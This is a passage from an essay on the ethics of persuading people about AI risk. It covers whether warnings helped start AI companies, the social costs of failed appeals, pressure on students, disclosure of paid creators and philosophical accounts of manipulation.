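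His remedy is to explain more to each person. He wants listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which would also keep them from merely deferring. So he prefers repeated conversations between people who already know each other to what he calls "viral blasts". In his own series on how important AI could be, he discussed the danger before discussing how soon it might arrive. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out, because he expected hosts who were already interested to treat the subject more carefully. He doesn't claim to have got every trade-off right.

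Friends have an advantage over advertisers because they can find out a month later what the listener remembers and correct any mistakes. But the speaker has to ask, and many people who have just won an argument would rather not reopen it.

### Whether warnings helped to start the AI companies

Some critics think warnings about AI have already backfired on a huge scale. The harshest, Landau-Taylor (2025), argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that campaigners spent two decades telling technologists that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and that some technologists responded by trying to build it.

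There is fairly good evidence that campaigners helped DeepMind, now part of Google, find its first funding. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, now called MIRI, and according to Landau-Taylor he met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a role in the introduction. Landau-Taylor calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, another critical early investor. That seems overstated, because Tallinn has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

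For OpenAI, the main evidence is what its founders have said. In February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), had got many people interested in it, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the tweet, took it as a retort, since Yudkowsky had recently criticised people like Altman for endangering humanity. Altman may have exaggerated to annoy him.

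Elon Musk has given a different explanation for why OpenAI exists. When he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, he testified that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his claim that OpenAI exists because of this insult. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he couldn't control it, according to Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026), in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*.

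Musk had an obvious interest in describing his motives as charitable. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), though that doesn't settle what moved him in 2015. In a less self-serving admission two months later, he said that founding OpenAI, and the later split that created Anthropic, had unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026).

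Unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story, who keeps half the message, Musk clearly kept the part about danger, since he told the jury that AI "could also kill us all". If his testimony is honest, he accepted the whole warning and concluded that Google needed a safer competitor. Better explanations wouldn't have prevented this. People who warn someone rich or unusually gifted therefore have to consider what that person might do if they agree.

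Keeping the warning private doesn't do much to prevent it from leading someone to start an AI company. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had avoided writing about AI in public and only tried to connect with people privately, reasoning that this at least hadn't helped bring about OpenAI. But the reported links between warnings and new AI companies are mostly small gatherings and personal contacts. Thiel met DeepMind's founder at an event. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference months before they co-founded the company. A dinner party with two people who could start an AI company might carry more risk than a public talk to thousands who couldn't.

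#### What would have happened otherwise

How much harm this did depends on when someone else would have built the same technology. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a claim from LessWrong that people worried about AI had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". In the discussion of that claim, one participant estimated that these people had brought advanced AI forward by about five years. Elsewhere, another person guessed six months to a year.

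People who give low estimates point out that Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever and many others were already working on AI for their own reasons, and that the computer games industry would have kept making chips faster and cheaper. On this view, if the companies gave AI research a ten-year head start, a world without them would have begun serious work ten years later but with much better chips, and might have narrowed the gap to four years or less.

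Others reply that a technology can stall for decades when nobody is excited about it, as they say solar power did after the 1970s. They think the founders' belief in general AI led them to spend money on very large models when more cautious companies would not have, though there is no way to test this.

Even if people agreed on the number of years, they could still disagree about whether the warnings did more harm than good. Karnofsky thinks a world in which nobody had raised awareness would be worse, because although it might have more time left before dangerous AI, almost no one would be working on the danger. He isn't neutral, since he helped build the community that works on it and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the LessWrong quotation on Marginal Revolution, didn't share the regret it expressed and admired how much influence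 these movements had had.

The same disagreement extends to funding. In 2017 Karnofsky's organisation gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million, and he received a seat on its board. Landau-Taylor counts the grant among the ways campaigners sped AI up, but a contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, thought it was probably the organisation's best grant ever.

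The warnings and introductions probably helped found at least one of these companies, but we can only guess how many years were lost as a result. Some people saw the danger in advance. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up AI. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would be larger. We have only his account of those conversations, but people could clearly have asked the question at the time.

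### What a failed appeal costs

Musk and Page's friendship also ended after they argued about AI risk, though Musk's warning may not have been the cause. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever away from Google. Most people who warn a friend don't also recruit the friend's star employee, so the more usual consequences are probably awkwardness and a reputation for being obsessed, like the social penalties at work that people reported in 2022.

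Psychologists have found that trust is generally easier to lose than to gain. Paul Slovic asked students how invented news stories would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant, and bad news lowered their trust much more than good news raised it. A friend has built up more goodwill than a plant manager, so the study may overstate how easily a friend would lose trust.

How a speaker loses trust seems to matter a lot. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a money game with a partner who let them down in the early rounds. Trust largely recovered if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also lied. If friendships work the same way, an honest appeal that fails will do limited damage, but a friend who discovers that you exaggerated may discount what you say for years.

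Precise predictions are risky when a speaker relies on personal trust. If he tells his sister that AI will take her job by next summer and she still has it then, she will probably take his later warnings less seriously, even if he was right about the general direction. He could instead tell her how likely he thinks she is to lose her job and what would change his mind.

People also disagree about whether to raise the subject with everyone. In one online discussion, a man asked how to make acquaintances care as much as possible about AI. Someone replied that telling your mother-in-law the world is doomed won't help, because only a few people can work on the problem full time. The man answered that politicians pay attention when many people care, and that people deserve a say in their future. He also admitted that he got unhappy when nobody knew what he was talking about. That is an understandable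 reason to talk to a friend, but it is about his own needs, and he should probably not confuse it with outreach.

Another participant advised asking people about their own work first and bringing up AI only if they ask about your interests. The listener can then easily avoid the subject without ending the friendship.

### When the listener can't easily say no

People may agree out of caution with a speaker who has power over them, and the speaker may mistake this for persuasion. A student can't change the subject as easily as a friend can when the speaker marks her essays, and an employee may wonder whether disagreeing will affect his promotion. Even a mentor who never thinks of punishing anyone has power over references and introductions.

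The potential harm is also much greater when the request concerns someone's career. If the speaker is wrong about AI, the student has still given up years of other work, while the speaker loses very little. A teacher can reduce the pressure by presenting the best objections, keeping the subject away from anything that affects marks, and referring interested students to someone with no power over them. An employer who circulates a petition can let people sign anonymously, as the organisers of the July letter did, and avoid checking who signed.

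Recruiting students matters because it seems to work. University groups topped the list of career influences in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey. That year, the Washington Post reported that wealthy donors were funding groups at Stanford and other elite universities that drew students into work on AI risk. Dave Banerjee, who had led the effective altruism group at Columbia University, argued in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) that such groups put too much effort into converting students and too little into helping them think for themselves.

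One defence of the groups is that banks and consulting firms recruit at the same universities with far more money, and few people accuse them of manipulation. Students are also adults, and some, such as Max Nadeau at Harvard, were already worried and were grateful to find others who were. But banks don't tell students that everyone may die if they choose another job, and they don't usually become the centre of students' social lives before the students choose a career.

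A student's career can also come to serve a different purpose from the one that attracted her. Landau-Taylor writes that effective altruism conferences invited leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit from 2015, and that prominent campaigners began to criticise those companies in public only in 2022. Some people who joined because they feared advanced AI will therefore have gone to work for companies that build it. Many of them work on safety there and think it is the best place for them. A mentor who recommends such a job should at least mention that other people with the same fears think taking it makes things worse.

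#### Distress

Telling people that they and their children may die can make them miserable. The best survey evidence is about climate change. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries how they felt about it. Around six in ten were very or extremely worried, and over 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. The survey can't show how much of this came from warnings, since many respondents had also lived through floods and heatwaves, but it suggests that frightening messages about the future affect some people's daily lives.

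Warning people can be justified even when it distresses them. A doctor who finds a tumour should tell the patient, although the news will be frightening. But the doctor has a treatment to discuss and arranges to see the patient again. Someone who warns a friend about AI often has no solution to offer, and the most useful thing he can do is suggest something manageable for the friend to do and get in touch again soon. He can also choose not to raise the subject with someone who is already struggling.

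In the worst case, fear may contribute to violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026, and a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomer" rhetoric. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and very many people have read it without attacking anyone. Still, the case gives friends a reason to notice when someone's worry turns into talk of revenge, something an author can't do for readers.

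### A field of people who already knew each other

Because friends tend to be alike, a cause that grows through friendship may keep the outlook of its first members. This makes cascades worse. If ten people trained in the same way agree, they may all have made the same mistake, and nobody in the group knows enough to spot it.

Janet Oganah, a video creator in the Frame Fellowship, lived most of her adult life in London and found that being in San Francisco makes you realise "who is not in the room". She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people may be starting to feel the effects of AI in completely different ways. Geoffrey Miller similarly complains about the lack of conservatives.

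However, survey data from effective altruism suggest that other ways of reaching people can draw a less gender-balanced group than personal contact does. The 2022 figures imply that women and non-binary people made up nearly half of those who first heard of the movement from a personal contact, but only about a third of other respondents.

Gender is only one kind of difference, and people who join through friends could still be more alike in politics or profession. The survey also leaves out people who considered the group but left because they saw nobody like themselves. A campaign that relies on friends could therefore pay attention to who is recruiting them. If the first ten recruits are all programmers, a nurse who brings in two colleagues may add more to the group's judgement than an eleventh programmer who brings in five.

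### Paid messengers and borrowed words

Followers who trust a video creator assume that she chose the subject and believes what she says about it. If a campaign paid her or wrote her script, followers may want to take that into account, but they can only do so if they know about it.

American consumer rules require people who endorse a product in advertising to disclose any payment that would affect how the audience judges the endorsement. The Federal Trade Commission's guides define a product broadly enough to include a company or an industry, so a creator whom an AI company pays to praise AI clearly has to disclose the payment. The rules less clearly cover a creator whom a nonprofit pays to warn about extinction, because she isn't selling anything. YouTube also asks creators to label videos that contain paid promotion. American election law generally makes campaigns report their spending,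 but doesn't make creators tell viewers that a campaign has paid them.

A case from party politics shows how this can go wrong. In August 2025 WIRED reported that a programme called Chorus was paying Democratic-leaning creators up to $8,000 a month, and that its contracts restricted them from revealing who funded it. Some of those involved disputed the report, saying the programme didn't control what creators said. Even if they were right, the audience couldn't judge that for itself without knowing about the funding.

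The funding of AI videos in 2025 and 2026 was more open. Campaign groups talked to reporters about their programmes, and Hank Green explained why he made the episode ControlAI sponsored. The Frame Fellowship is less well known. Its content rule covered only the subject of the videos, so fellows could reach their own conclusions. But a viewer who had followed someone for her book reviews could still reasonably wonder why she had suddenly become interested in AI.

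Knowing who paid for a video may not be enough, because funders have their own interests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn, the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump say that the movement's proposals would favour Anthropic. Those groups have at least as large a stake in the opposite outcome. A viewer who knows about only one side's investments will be misled. The newspaper's article disclosed a similar conflict, The Washington Post's content partnership with OpenAI, in a single sentence.

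No disclosure rule covers ordinary friends, even when a campaign writes their messages, as Outvote did for nearly all the texts in its trial. This hardly matters for a reminder to vote, but it matters for a text that says "I've been really worried about AI lately," because the recipient will take it as a sign of how the sender feels. An AI campaign could avoid the problem by giving volunteers facts and a deadline and letting them write the message themselves.

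### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but three accounts are common. One defines it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Another defines it as pressure that falls short of force, such as guilt or the threat of disapproval. The third, which the philosopher Robert Noggle developed, treats it as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator regards as faulty.

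Noggle's account is useful here because it allows strong emotions. Under it, a speaker may frighten a friend if he thinks her fear would be in proportion to the danger. He is manipulating her if he thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone but tells her that it certainly will. If he sincerely believes it is certain, he may be wrong, but he isn't manipulating her. The idea of pressure is better than Noggle's account at explaining the case of the teacher whose students feel they had better agree, since she may be sincere.

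None of these accounts rules out relying on trust. A listener who believes a friend because the friend has been careful and honest for years is using good evidence. The philosopher Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that, roughly, a trusting relationship is sound if it would survive each person learning what the other relies on to keep it going. This suggests that a speaker with a cause can ask whether the listener would object if she knew what the speaker was trying to do, and how.

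An open request, such as "I'm worried about this, and I'm hoping you'll write to your MP", carries little risk because it hides nothing. Hobbhahn's habit of starting with technical problems is probably safe too, because he was happy to discuss extinction when it came up. The man who wanted to persuade his acquaintances considered calling himself "mildly concerned" when he was terrified, so that they would take him seriously. That is riskier, because a listener who found out would have good reason to wonder what else he had adjusted.

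The test is most useful when someone pursues a harmless aim by a harmful method. Suppose an organiser befriends a student because she is good at mathematics and he wants her to work on AI safety. She might not mind that he hopes she will join, but mind very much that he wouldn't otherwise have spent time with her. The advice to ask about people's work before mentioning AI can pass or fail the test, depending on why someone follows it. The person who gave it recommended genuine interest, and said he learned a lot from these conversations, including about logistics from a supermarket worker. He also noted that people who feel heard are less guarded against new ideas. If that were the only reason for listening to them, many would object.

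The same question applies to the PauseAI campaigner who approached the artists, and to any campaign that starts with jobs and hopes to bring up extinction later. The artists may not mind that campaigners worry more about extinction if they also care about artists' income. But if the campaigners would drop the subject of income as soon as the artists joined, they have misled the artists about what they were joining.

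The test gives some wrong answers. A man who hates all advice will object to even the most honest warning, and that doesn't make the warning manipulative. In his case, it helps to ask whether he objects to something the speaker hid. A student who admires her mentor completely may approve of anything he does, including things she would resent a few years later. She is harder to protect, because her approval comes from the same trust that the mentor may be exploiting. The mentor would do better to ask whether she would still approve if she had a friend outside the field whose judgement she trusted as much as his, and to encourage her to talk to someone like that before she decides.
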